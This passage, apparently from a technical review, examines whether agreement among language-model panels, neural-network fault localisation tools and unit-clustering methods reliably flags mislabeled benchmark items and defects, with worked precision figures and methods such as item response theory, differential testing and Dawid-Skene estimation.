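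On the corrected labels, GPT-4's measured accuracy rose from 73 to 83 percent, while a small model trained on the original labels fell from second place to eighth out of nine. But the experts checked only disputed labels, so every correction moved a label toward the panel's answer and could only raise the panel's score.

A second test avoids this problem. It uses SummEval, a dataset in which crowd workers and experts had already rated every summary from 1 to 5, whether or not a model disputed the rating. Nahum and colleagues treated the crowd's ratings as the recorded labels. Where two newer models differed from the crowd by more than one point, the experts' rating was usually closer to the models', especially when the models were confident. But these crowd workers were unusually poor raters, and their ratings barely correlated with the experts'.

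### Ten models and 1,140 flags

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, found much lower precision with more recent models. They ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with readable answers agreed on an answer that differed from the recorded one. This produced 1,140 flags, and GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them by searching official sources, such as the US National Vulnerability Database.

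| Result of the check | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded answer correct (false alarm) | 653 | 65.4% |
| Recorded answer wrong, models correct | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Undecided | 91 | 9.1% |

One confirmed error is in a question about the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The recorded answer was 60 bytes, and most of the models correctly answered 52. Other cases are less clear. For one software vulnerability, the official database lists two severity assessments, one matching the recorded answer and the other matching the models. GPT-5.4 classed the recorded answer as wrong because the vulnerability's description mentions only a loss of service.

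Replacing the recorded answer with the models' answer on all 998 questions would have corrected 238 labels and introduced errors into 653. Berriche and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for choosing which labels to check but can't establish that a label is wrong.

Their results could also have shown whether flags are more reliable when more models agree. At least 75 percent of the models agreed on 405 of the flags, and all of them agreed on 84. The appendix gives these counts but not how many flags in either group were right, although the researchers already have most of the verdicts needed to calculate this. Separate figures for each benchmark would also help, because about 70 percent of all the flags came from a single one, AthenaBench.

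### Why accurate panels raise so many false alarms

Suppose 3 percent of the labels in a dataset are wrong. A panel of models flags 90 percent of the wrong labels, but it also agrees on a wrong alternative for 5 percent of the correctly labeled items. In a dataset of 1,000 items, it would flag 27 of the 30 wrong labels and about 49 of the 970 correct ones. Only 36 percent of its flags would be right, even though it would judge about 95 percent of the labels correctly.

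| Share of labels that are wrong | Precision with 5% false alarms | Precision with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 3% | 36% | 74% |
| 20% | 82% | 96% |

If 3 percent of labels are wrong, the panel can reach 90 percent precision only if it flags no more than about 0.3 percent of the correctly labeled items.

This explains how Berriche and colleagues' panel could have lower precision without being more prone to false alarms. If their unchecked flags resemble the checked ones, the panel raised false alarms on only about 1.5 percent of the questions, while Nahum and colleagues' panel raised them on about 18 percent of the correctly labeled items. The flags from Nahum and colleagues' panel were right more often because about 13 percent of the labels in their data were wrong, whereas Berriche and colleagues confirmed errors in only about 0.5 percent of theirs. If 13 percent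 of labels were wrong, a panel with a 1.5 percent false-alarm rate would need to catch only half of the errors for 83 percent of its flags to be right.

The number of possible answers also affects how often mistaken raters agree. Two raters who are both wrong must agree if there are only two labels. With more labels, independent raters would often make different mistakes, which would not produce a flag, but language models tend to choose the same wrong option.

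*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) measured how often three models agreed on an answer that contradicted the key in MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models both contradicted the key, they chose the same option 64 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 26 to 27 percent expected by chance. On 134 questions, all the readable answers were the same and contradicted the key. If three independent models each missed 40 percent of the questions and chose at random among three wrong options, they would all give the same wrong answer on about 11 questions.

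Most of those 134 questions must therefore have either a wrong label or an option that misleads all the models, and the models' agreement doesn't show which. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* reports that people who relabeled MMStar found errors at a similar rate, but those errors could be in different questions.

### Which models disagree

The highest precision comes from Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They collected answers from 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks and used the models' abilities, not just the number that disagreed with each label. Their method comes from educational testing. For each item, it estimates the probability that a model of ability θ will give the recorded answer:

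P = c + (d − c) / [1 + e^(−a(θ − b))]

Here b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The floor c is the probability for very weak models, and the ceiling d is the probability for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit this curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once at 0. If the second curve fits better, the strongest models tend to reject the recorded answer, and the item is probably mislabeled.

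They ranked the items by how much better the second curve fit. Of the top 200, 95 percent had wrong labels, not counting items where more than one answer was acceptable. Ranking items by how many of the ten best models rejected the label gave 91.5 percent. Counting all 114 models equally gave only 73.5 percent, so which models reject a label can matter more than how many do.

These figures cover only the most suspicious items, so they aren't comparable with Berriche and colleagues' 23.8 percent. Of all 874 items the method flagged, 81 percent were mislabeled or open to more than one answer.

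The method loses its advantage with small panels. Among the top 100 items, its precision fell from 98 percent with all 114 models to 85 percent with 15 and 71 percent with seven. With seven models, counting disagreements did slightly better, at 75 percent.

Land and Bikel also examined 27 items on which all 108 general-purpose language models in the panel rejected the recorded answer. They judged 22 of the labels to be wrong and the other five to be matters of taste, so none of the 27 was a clear false alarm. The panel included both very weak and strong models, and it seems unlikely that a subtle trap would mislead all of them. Most of the 27 labels were obvious errors. One marked a single sentence about escargot as better than a full recipe, although the user had asked how to make it.

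But many of the 27 successes are related. Fifteen come from one part of one benchmark, which paired very short "better" answers with long "worse" ones, and four are versions of a single fraction problem. Three of the matters of taste also suggest that the models share a bias. In each, both answers to a mathematics problem were correct, and every model preferred the one with neater formatting.

Agreement among only the strong models is weaker evidence that a label is wrong. Land and Bikel applied their method to 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and assumed the labels were correct because experts had written and validated them. The method flagged six of the questions. On these, weaker models answered almost at random and stronger ones converged on the same plausible alternative, which is the pattern a wrong label would also produce.

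In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), all seven runs contradicted the recorded answer on two GPQA questions. A manual check found independent evidence that one of those recorded answers was wrong. The researchers also examined two other suspicious questions and found that one was ambiguous and the other listed the same wrong option twice.

Models can also correctly flag a label as wrong but agree on a wrong replacement. One arithmetic problem in Land and Bikel's data asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The recorded answer is 150. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options, so whichever alternative the models agreed on was also wrong.

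### Who checked the flags

These precision figures depend on the people or models that decided which labels were wrong.

| Study | Checker | Relationship to the panel | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nahum and colleagues | Two of the authors | Did not see the panel's answers | About 46% of flags |
| Berriche and colleagues | GPT-5.4 with web search | Also a panel member | 23.8% of 998 flags |
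| Land and Bikel, top 200 | GPT-5.4 | Also a panel member; read other models' arguments | 95% |
| Land and Bikel, unanimous | The authors | Knew that every model had rejected the label | 22 of 27 |

Nahum and colleagues' check is the most independent of these, because the experts saw neither the recorded labels nor the models' answers. Their judgments were still uncertain, since agreement between them (kappa) was only 0.49 before they discussed their differences and 0.85 afterward.

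A checker that belongs to the panel may share the panel's mistakes and confirm false alarms, which would make precision look too high. This can't explain Berriche and colleagues' low figure, because their checker, GPT-5.4, rejected most of the flags. The check could also make precision look too low. Many cybersecurity questions take their answers from the same official sources that GPT-5.4 searched, so it may have confirmed only that the label was copied correctly. Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's decisions and confirmed 46, which suggests that neither bias was large.

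Land and Bikel's 95 percent figure is more vulnerable to mistakes that models share. Their checker, GPT-5.4, read up to three models' arguments for each answer but did not look anything up. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel barely changed the ranking, so its own vote had little effect. But if strong models share a misconception, the checker probably shares it too. Land and Bikel acknowledge this, and they also reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand.

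People outside the panel have also checked small samples of the reported errors in two other audits, with good results. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) used an automated audit to find errors in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations. Physicians reviewed seven of the reported errors and confirmed all of them, which is still consistent with a true precision as low as 65 percent.

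*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) is more informative because its reviewers also looked at items that the models considered sound. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Language models audited its tasks in two rounds and agreed on 1,400 of them, and experts decided the other 107. Reviewers who had not seen the models' conclusions then examined 90 of the 1,400. They found two mistakes, and in both the models had reported a defect that wasn't there. Both were among the 25 tasks sampled from a category of 149, so about 8 percent of the verdicts in that category may be wrong.

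These models probably did better than Berriche and colleagues' panel partly because they examined each task for defects and wrote a report. The panel only answered the questions, and the flag came from comparing its answers with the key, just as PairSmell compares its tools' groupings with the folders. A rater that answers a question incorrectly will contradict a correct label without having considered whether the label is wrong.

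Models may report too many errors even when they look for errors directly. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) used a panel of models to look for mistakes in English translations of Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The panel found 97.4 percent of the errors the author had marked, but it also reported minor errors in many translations the author considered valid. An editor could reasonably use such a panel to decide what to reread, but counting its flags would overstate how many translations were wrong.

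When reviewers have time to check only a few flags, the most relevant measure is the share of those flags that are correct. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) ranks questions by how unusual the pattern of models' answers is and reports the share of top-ranked questions that experts confirm as invalid. It found that no single ranking method caught all the invalid questions.

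## Does agreement among detectors find defects in trained neural networks?

When a neural network performs badly, the cause may be a poor choice of architecture or training settings rather than wrong labels. Fault localisation tools try to identify which choice was at fault. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) ran four of these tools on the same 22 faulty networks in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*. Their results can be used to check how reliable a diagnosis is when two tools agree on it.

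### How the four tools work

DeepFD learns from examples. Cao, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepFD*, planted faults in 233 networks to create 4,460 faulty versions. While each version trained, they recorded 20 signals, such as its loss, its accuracy and the size of its weights. Eight statistics for each signal, such as its mean and variance, give 160 numbers per network. Three classifiers use these numbers to predict which of five settings are wrong:

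- the loss function
- the optimiser, which is the procedure that updates the weights
- the activation functions, which turn each unit's input into its output
- the learning rate
- the number of epochs, or passes through the training data

DeepFD reports every fault that any of the three classifiers predicts, along with the lines of code where the programmer chose that setting.

DeepDiagnosis also monitors training, but it uses fixed rules to check for symptoms such as weights that never change or a loss that doesn't fall. According to *DeepDiagnosis* (2021), a decision tree then maps the symptom to a fix. The tool often stops training as soon as it detects a symptom, and it reports a short message, such as advice to change the activation function in a particular layer.

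UMLAUT checks a program against ten rules of thumb, which its developers collected from textbooks, courses, blogs and software documentation. Some rules apply to the program itself, mainly to its activation functions. Others apply during training. For example, one gives a warning if accuracy on held-out data exceeds 95 percent after the third epoch, which is suspiciously fast. UMLAUT then lists every rule the program breaks.

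Neuralint looks for bugs without training the network. *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes how it converts the program into a graph, removes unnecessary detail and searches for known bug patterns. One of Neuralint's 23 rules is that the initial weights in a layer should not all be the same, because the units could then never become different from one another.

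DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT thus get much of their evidence from the same training signals, while Neuralint uses only the program.

### What each tool found

Thirteen of the 22 networks classify handwritten digits, small photographs or news stories, and each had a single planted fault. The other nine came from questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow and had between one and five faults each. They were the only programs in DeepFD's own benchmark of 58 that researchers could reliably reproduce.

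*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) extended the study to GPT-4, a language model now far behind the best. The researchers gave it each program ten times and asked for a list of possible faults. One of them then translated its answers into the study's fault types.

In both studies, an answer counted as correct if it named something that the known repair changes. Detection rate and precision in the next table refer to individual faults and are averaged over the 22 networks.

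| Tool | Detection rate | Precision | Detection rate with alternative repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 31% | 19% | 61% |
| DeepDiagnosis | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Neuralint | 22% | 23% | 39% |
| UMLAUT | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 84% | 39% | 91% |

A faulty network can have more than one good repair, so for the last column Humbatova and colleagues scored each tool against whichever repair best matched its answer. They searched for alternative repairs by changing one setting at a time and training each variant ten times. They kept the variants that performed at least as well as the known repair, which gave them alternatives for 18 of the 22 networks, including 240 for one network.

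Accepting a match with any of many repairs is fairer to a tool that suggests a different fix that works. But it can only raise the detection rate, and a tool that names several settings for every network will often match a repair by luck. Scoring random guesses the same way would have shown how much luck contributes.

That comparison matters most for DeepFD. By a count from the published tables, it named 57 faults across the benchmark, 10 of which matched the known repairs. Picking the same number of faults at random for each network, from the five types DeepFD can report, would get about 13 right on average. Its lead over the other three older tools therefore seems to come from naming more faults, not from choosing them well.

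A likely reason is that classifiers like DeepFD's learn to recognize programs instead of faults. Jahan (2026), in *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs*, trained a simple classifier to distinguish four types of planted fault in 38 programs. When the training data included other runs of the same programs, its balanced accuracy (the average share correct for each fault type) was 46.9 percent. On programs absent from the training data, this fell to 27.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The gap was larger with a random forest, one of DeepFD's three types of classifier.

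GPT-4 may have had the Stack Overflow questions and their answers in its training data. This can't be the main reason for its lead, because it found every planted fault but only 62 percent of the real ones. Kim and colleagues attribute its success to how repetitive such mistakes are. A planted fault is also the only thing wrong with the program, which probably makes it easier to spot.

### When two tools name the same fault

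Neither study reports how often the tools agreed, but both list the fault types each tool named for each network. The next table is calculated from those lists for the four older tools. A suggestion is one fault type for one network, and it counts as correct if the researchers matched it to one of the 37 true faults. DeepDiagnosis once offered three alternatives, which count as one suggestion.

| Tools making the suggestion | Suggestions | Correct | Precision | Share of true faults found |
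|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 76 | 21 | 28% | 57% |
| Exactly one | 64 | 16 | 25% | 43% |
| At least two | 12 | 5 | 42% | 14% |
| At least three | 2 | 1 | 50% | 3% |
| All four | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |

Suggestions from two or more tools were correct more often than suggestions from only one, but 12 cases are too few to rule out chance. Requiring two tools to agree would also miss 32 of the 37 faults.

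In one of the false agreements, the planted fault was a bad choice of initial weights in the first layer of a network that classifies digits. DeepFD, DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT all reported the learning rate as the fault, and only Neuralint identified the weights, so a majority vote would have picked the learning rate. The first three tools all monitor training, where bad initial weights and a bad learning rate can produce similar symptoms. Neuralint could find the cause because it checks how the program sets the weights.

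The suggestion to change the learning rate still had some value, because some of the alternative repairs for this network change it together with one other setting. At least three of the seven false agreements are part of an alternative repair that works, and counting those as correct would raise the precision of agreement from 42 to at least 67 percent. Suggestions from a single tool would also score higher, so the increase doesn't show that agreement adds more than it seemed to.

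### A false alarm that two tools share

These counts leave out the tools' most common mistake, which was recommending softmax for a last layer that already used it. Softmax turns a network's final outputs into probabilities that add up to 1, and is the usual activation function for the last layer of a network that sorts inputs into several classes. UMLAUT advised changing the last layer to softmax in 20 of the 22 cases, and DeepDiagnosis did so in 15. The last layer was already softmax in 73 percent of UMLAUT's cases and 67 percent of DeepDiagnosis's. Neuralint made the same mistake once.

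DeepDiagnosis therefore gave this needless advice for about ten networks. UMLAUT gave the same advice for all but two networks in the benchmark, so both tools must have been wrong on at least eight of the same networks.

Cao and colleagues explain that UMLAUT's developers built it for classification and assumed that the last layer always uses softmax. This assumption accounts for false alarms on networks that rightly use another function, but not on networks that already use softmax. In a different set of programs, *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024) found that UMLAUT reported an activation fault every time, which gave it the best detection rate for that type of fault.

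A tool that flags every program scores well at detection on a benchmark that contains only faulty ones. When Cao and colleagues tested UMLAUT on 52 faulty programs, it detected a fault in 50 but identified a correct cause in only 14.

Humbatova and colleagues removed the needless softmax advice before scoring the tools. This makes sense for measuring what else the tools can do, but a programmer using them would have seen that advice. Including it would add about eight false agreements to the 12 in the table. Only about a quarter of the agreements would then be correct, making them no more reliable than a suggestion from one tool.

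The benchmark also contains no fault-free networks, so it can't show how often several tools would report the same fault in one. A programmer whose network performs poorly may not know whether a setting is wrong or the task is hard, and would need that false-alarm rate to interpret agreement among the tools.

### Adding a language model to the panel

Agreement was more informative when one of the tools was GPT-4. Its published answers contain 78 suggestions. Of these, 30 matched a suggestion from at least one older tool, and 17 of the 30 were correct (57 percent). Of the 48 that GPT-4 made alone, only 10 were correct (21 percent). These figures were also calculated from the tables. GPT-4 received the code but no training signals, so its errors probably overlapped less with those of the tools that monitor training.

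Most of the 13 false agreements were on the same advice, to change the number of epochs. GPT-4 gave this advice for 17 of the 22 networks and DeepFD for 11. Both gave it for nine networks, and it was correct for one of them. If each tool had given the advice just as often but for networks picked at random, they would have agreed on about 8.5 networks on average. A programmer who knew how often each tool gives this advice would therefore have had no reason to trust it more when both gave it.

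### When disagreement raises the flag

Differential testing uses disagreement, rather than agreement, as a sign of a defect. Engineers give the same input to several networks that do the same job, and flag the input if the networks give different answers. If the input has only one right answer, at least one network must be wrong. Engineers can tell this without labeling the input, although the disagreement doesn't show which network made the error.

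*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to search for such inputs. It starts with an input x that all the networks put in the same class, then alters x until one network changes its answer. If Fₖ(x) is the probability that network k gives to the original class, the method picks one network, j, and changes x in small steps that increase

[sum of Fₖ(x) over the other networks] − λ₁Fⱼ(x) + λ₂f(x)

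The first two parts keep the other networks' confidence in the original answer high while lowering network j's. The last part, f(x), is the output of a unit that earlier tests left inactive, and including it makes the tests exercise more of the network. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance these aims.

The only changes allowed are those that should not affect the right answer, such as darkening a photograph. In one example, a driving network correctly steered left on the original image but steered right, into a guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

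An error shared by all the tools can cause a false alarm in PairSmell, but in differential testing it causes a missed defect, because the method flags only disagreements. Pei and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but considered it minor because they expected that separately built networks would rarely all make the same mistake.

The nine language-model judges from the earlier section on model panels allow a rough check of that expectation. Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of them, was wrong on 282 of 1,000 items. Differential testing would have flagged 253 of these errors (90 percent), because at least one other judge gave a different answer. It would have missed the other 29, on which all nine judges gave the same wrong answer. It would also have flagged 428 items that Qwen3-32B got right, so only 37 percent of the flagged items would have been ones Qwen3-32B got wrong.

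Engineers can also compare copies of a single network. In *CRADLE* (2019), Pham, Lutellier and colleagues ran the same trained networks on three software libraries and found 12 bugs. Any difference in the copies' outputs had to come from the libraries. This kind of test can't find a fault in the network itself, because every copy has the same fault.

### Could PairSmell's method work inside a network?

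PairSmell's tools group files, and the nearest equivalent for a neural network would be to group its units, the small elements that make up each layer. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) tested eight ways of grouping units. They trained 270 small networks to recognize handwritten digits and kept the 249 that were at least 80 percent accurate.

Each method begins by measuring the similarity between every pair of units in a layer. Two "upstream" measures depend on what makes the units respond. One compares the units' responses to the same images, and the other compares their sensitivity to changes in individual pixels. Two "downstream" measures depend on how the units affect the rest of the network. One compares their influence on the final outputs, and the other measures how much one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other unit. Lange and colleagues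 used each measure with and without a correction for scale, which makes eight methods.

A program then searches for the grouping with the highest modularity score:

Q = sum over all groups of (w − a²)

Here w is the share of the layer's total similarity that is between units in the group, and a is that share plus half the share between the group's units and units in other groups. Subtracting a² removes the similarity expected within the group by chance. If all the units are in one group, w and a are both 1 and Q is 0. If the units form two equal groups with no similarity between the groups, w and a are both 0.5 for each group and Q is 0.5.

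Lange and colleagues expected the eight methods to give broadly similar groupings. The upstream methods usually agreed with one another, as did the downstream methods, but there was little agreement between the two families. Correcting for scale made little difference. The eight methods therefore provide far fewer than eight independent sources of evidence, and the result of a majority vote would depend largely on how many methods from each family it included.

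The researchers also applied the methods to 500 untrained networks with random weights. Much of the agreement among the downstream methods also appeared in these networks. That agreement can't reflect anything the networks had learned, so it must come from the methods or from how the layers are arranged. The upstream methods began to agree only after training, so their agreement is more likely to reflect something real about the trained network.

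Two units do not necessarily have a problem just because all the methods group them together. Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches units off, increased modularity more than any other technique in the study. Lange and colleagues found that it made units within a group behave almost like copies of one another, perhaps so that one could replace another that was off. This redundancy may be useful.

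PairSmell also needs a recorded decision to check, such as a developer's choice of folder for each file. Most networks have no such record, because nobody decides which units in a layer belong together. Some researchers do build networks from separate parts, and those divisions could take the place of folders. But Lange and colleagues cite a study in which parts with extremely few connections between them did not always have different functions, so a grouping based on what the units do could contradict the designers' division.

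Repeated training runs are harder to use as raters than PairSmell's four tools. The tools all group the same files, but a unit in one trained network has no obvious counterpart in another, so someone would have to match units across networks before counting how often two of them are in the same group. Lange and colleagues trained nine networks with each combination of settings but compared groupings only within the same network, so their results don't show whether a second training run would produce the same modules.

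They also did not test the groupings against known defects. Such a test could start with the networks in Humbatova and colleagues' benchmark, each of which has a known planted fault. But a fault such as a wrong learning rate affects the whole network and might not put any particular pair of units in the wrong group.

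## How can a panel's agreement be tested before it is trusted?

The surest way to test a panel is to have people check a sample of the items it has judged. An engineer with four raters can group the items by how many raters flagged them, from none to four, and draw a random sample from each group. Reviewers then decide which of the sampled items are flawed. Plotting the share of flawed items against the number of flags gives an estimate of how likely an item is to be flawed at each level of agreement.

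The number of items to review follows from the usual formula for a margin of error at 95 percent confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

Here p is the share of flawed items in the group and n is the number reviewed. The margin is widest when p is one half, and reviewing 96 items then gives a margin of 10 percentage points. Four raters produce five groups, so reviewing 96 items from each takes 480 reviews, whether the dataset has ten thousand items or ten million.

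In the running example, where 2 percent of items are flawed, this audit would quickly expose shared false alarms. The next table compares raters that err separately with raters that all flag the same 1 percent of sound items.

| Raters that flag the item | Share flawed: separate errors | Share flawed: shared false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| One | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Two | 10% | 12% |
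| Three | 70% | 76% |
| Four | 98% | 33% |

Reviewers would confirm about 94 of a sample of 96 unanimous flags in one case and about 31 in the other. The fall from three flags to four indicates shared false alarms.

The audit should include unflagged items because any flaw that every rater misses is among them, but a sample of 96 is too small. When all four raters miss the same 10 percent of flaws, the running example has 204 flawed items among about 64,500 unflagged ones. A sample of 96 has only a 26 percent chance of including any of them, and a 95 percent chance takes about 950 reviews. If reviewers find no flaws in 96 unflagged items, the true share of flawed items could still be about 3 percent, or nearly 2,000 missed flaws.

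Reviewers should not know how many raters flagged an item, and they need a written definition of a flaw before they start. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared language models and other programs that look for invented citations in scientific papers. The top-ranked program depended on whether a citation of a real paper with the wrong details, such as the wrong conference, counted as invented.

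### Planting defects

When natural flaws are too rare to sample, an engineer can plant some. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted 150 errors, five in each item under review, to test whether one language model's review improves on another's. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (2026) inserted known errors into valid chains of reasoning, because no labels existed for the errors its judge was supposed to find.

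Planting defects works best for measuring shared misses. If each of four raters misses 30 percent of the planted defects and their misses are independent, all four should miss only 0.8 percent. If all four miss 10 percent, they share a blind spot. Precision is harder to measure this way. *When Does a Second Model Help?* counted only the planted errors, so when a reviewer correctly reported an error that was already in the text, the report was scored as a false alarm.

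Planted defects can also be easier to find than natural ones. When GPT-4 looked for faults in neural networks, it found every planted fault but only 62 percent of the real ones. Even a planted defect that looks realistic can be a poor substitute for the defects people make. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people judged faulty programs that a language model had written to look like students' work. They mistook 84 percent of the model's programs for real student programs, and rated the model's programs as more plausible than the real ones. But the model mostly made clean, single mistakes, such as a wrong condition, while the students' errors were messier.

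The same concern applies to design flaws. Researchers have created examples of Feature Envy by moving functions at random between classes in good projects. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Based Feature Envy Detection Boosted by Real-World Examples*, warn that these flaws may differ essentially from those that developers create. A function moved at random still has all its ties to its old class, whereas a developer who misplaced a function probably had some reason for putting it there.

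Planted defects aren't always easier to catch, though. In *JuryProbe*, a panel of three small language models accepted 42.7 percent of claims in which the researchers had changed a number, but only 2.9 percent of the false claims in CREAK, a collection of common-sense statements. A changed number, such as a wrong release date, is hard to notice without looking it up. Planted defects should therefore be of the kinds that occur in practice. One good way to get them is to put back defects that somebody has already found and repaired, although this leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

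### Estimating error rates from votes alone

In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates when nobody knows the right answers. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used it to label videos of people watching a screen, describes the steps:

1. Guess the right answer for each item from the raters' votes.
2. Treat those guesses as correct and calculate each rater's error rates.
3. Guess the answers again, giving more weight to the raters that now seem more accurate.
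4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

Three raters' accuracy can be estimated from their votes alone, without knowing the correct verdicts. With two possible verdicts, there are seven unknowns: the base rate and each rater's detection rate and false-alarm rate. The votes can combine in eight ways, and because the shares of those combinations must add up to 1, they provide seven independent numbers. That is just enough to solve for the unknowns, provided that the raters are better than chance. But the equations hold only if the raters are conditionally independent, meaning that once the correct verdict is known, one rater's vote doesn't help predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption.

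Dawid and Skene's method can work very well on suitable data. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve annotators, two of whom were usually wrong. With three annotators per item, the method was right 88.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.2 percent for a majority vote. When mediocre annotators replaced the two bad ones, the method's lead shrank to about 3 percentage points.

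The method gives badly wrong results when raters share false alarms. The next table shows what it would produce from the votes in the running example if all four raters flagged the same 1 percent of sound items.

| | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 2% | 2.5% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 87% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 9.3% |
| Precision of a unanimous flag | 33% | 99.5% |

All the raters flag the same 980 sound items, and the method counts these flags as correct because it assumes that independent raters would almost never all flag the same sound item. This shared error raises its estimate of the raters' accuracy, which in turn raises the probability it assigns to their unanimous flags being right. The same thing may have happened with Kohli's nine judges.

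Gorbett and colleagues tested the method on pairs of language models that judged whether claims were true. Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so the method's estimate of the lower error rate should be an upper limit on their shared errors. For the models' written answers, the actual rate of shared errors exceeded this estimated limit in 132 of 379 comparisons, including 51 of 78 on a set of film reviews.

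*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a way to detect correlated errors. With four raters, an engineer can solve the equations separately for each group of three. If a rater's estimated error rate differs between groups, the raters' errors must be correlated. However, matching estimates don't prove independence. The four raters in the running example are interchangeable, so every group of three would give the same wrong estimates.

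Adding more judges doesn't fix a method that wrongly assumes they are independent. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove this for a panel whose members are each better than chance but sometimes give the wrong answer together. The method treats their agreement as overwhelming evidence, so its error rate stays above a fixed level however large the panel becomes. A method that correctly accounts for how the judges depend on one another can bring the error rate to zero.

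They also propose a method that estimates how strongly each pair of judges votes together and discounts redundant agreement. With six language models as judges, it did better than the older methods at rating relevance, toxicity and summaries. But the method requires assumptions about how the judges' votes depend on one another. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if errors can depend on one another in any way, the votes can only narrow the error rates to a range.

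### When two raters accept a claim and its opposite

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that two raters share some errors without knowing the right answers or assuming the raters are independent. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true, and ask each rater about both claims separately. A rater that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two raters each accept both claims, they have made the same mistake, whichever claim is false.

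In one pair used by Gorbett and colleagues, the first claim is that 61 is smaller than 72, and the second is that 61 is larger. Suppose two raters judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In six of the 10, both raters also accept the true claim, so anyone can see the contradiction. In the other four, at least one rater accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a flip. A flip looks like a correct answer, so the check proves a shared error rate of at least 6 percent when the real rate is 10 percent.

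The researchers tried the check on 15 openly available models, using four datasets of claims. It proved between 71 and 98 percent of the shared errors from the models' written answers, depending on the dataset. Much of this success came from a bias toward answering yes, which makes a model accept both claims. After the researchers adjusted for the bias, the range fell to between 30 and 78 percent.

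The check is weakest for raters that rarely contradict themselves. Gorbett and colleagues also read the models' internal activity with simple classifiers trained on both claims in each pair. On a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the check proved only 5 percent of the shared errors made by one type of classifier, and 73 percent of those errors were flips by both raters. A low result is therefore no evidence that a panel is safe. Without labels, the only certain upper limit on shared error is the proportion of pairs on which both raters accept the same claim, and those pairs usually include most of the ones they got right.

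The two claims in each pair also have to contradict each other. If both are true, two raters that accept both have made no mistake, but the check would report a shared error.

Using models from different families helped very little. With one type of classifier, the error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 between them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. By the joint-error formula, correlation accounts for only part of the shared error. The share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across individual pairs of models, so an engineer would learn much more from measuring a particular pair than from knowing who built the models.

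### Sending agreed claims to a source

*JuryProbe*, published in August 2026, uses known answers to decide when a panel's agreement needs a further check. Its three judges are small models from Meta, Alibaba and Google that accept or reject factual claims from memory. The danger is a shared miss, in which all three accept a false claim.

An engineer first gives the judges a set of claims known to be false. The panel counts as risky if it meets three conditions:

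- The average correlation between the judges' misses is above 0.15.
- All three judges accept the same false claim more than 1.5 times as often as independent errors would produce.
- A statistical test puts the probability of so many unanimous errors arising by chance below 5 percent.

When a panel is risky, the same three judges recheck every claim that the majority accepted, this time with a trusted source, while claims that the majority rejected stay rejected.

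The main tests used true claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and altered copies with a wrong number or name. The three judges unanimously accepted 19 percent of the claims with wrong numbers, about 2.7 times as many as expected if their errors were independent. The next table shows how the final decisions changed.

| Claims and method | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Model calls with a source |
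|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers: majority, no source | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Numbers: *JuryProbe* | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| Numbers: source for every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |
| Names: majority, no source | 11.9% | 63.9% | 0 |
| Names: *JuryProbe* | 0% | 63.9% | 341 |
| Names: source for every claim | 0% | 100% | 900 |

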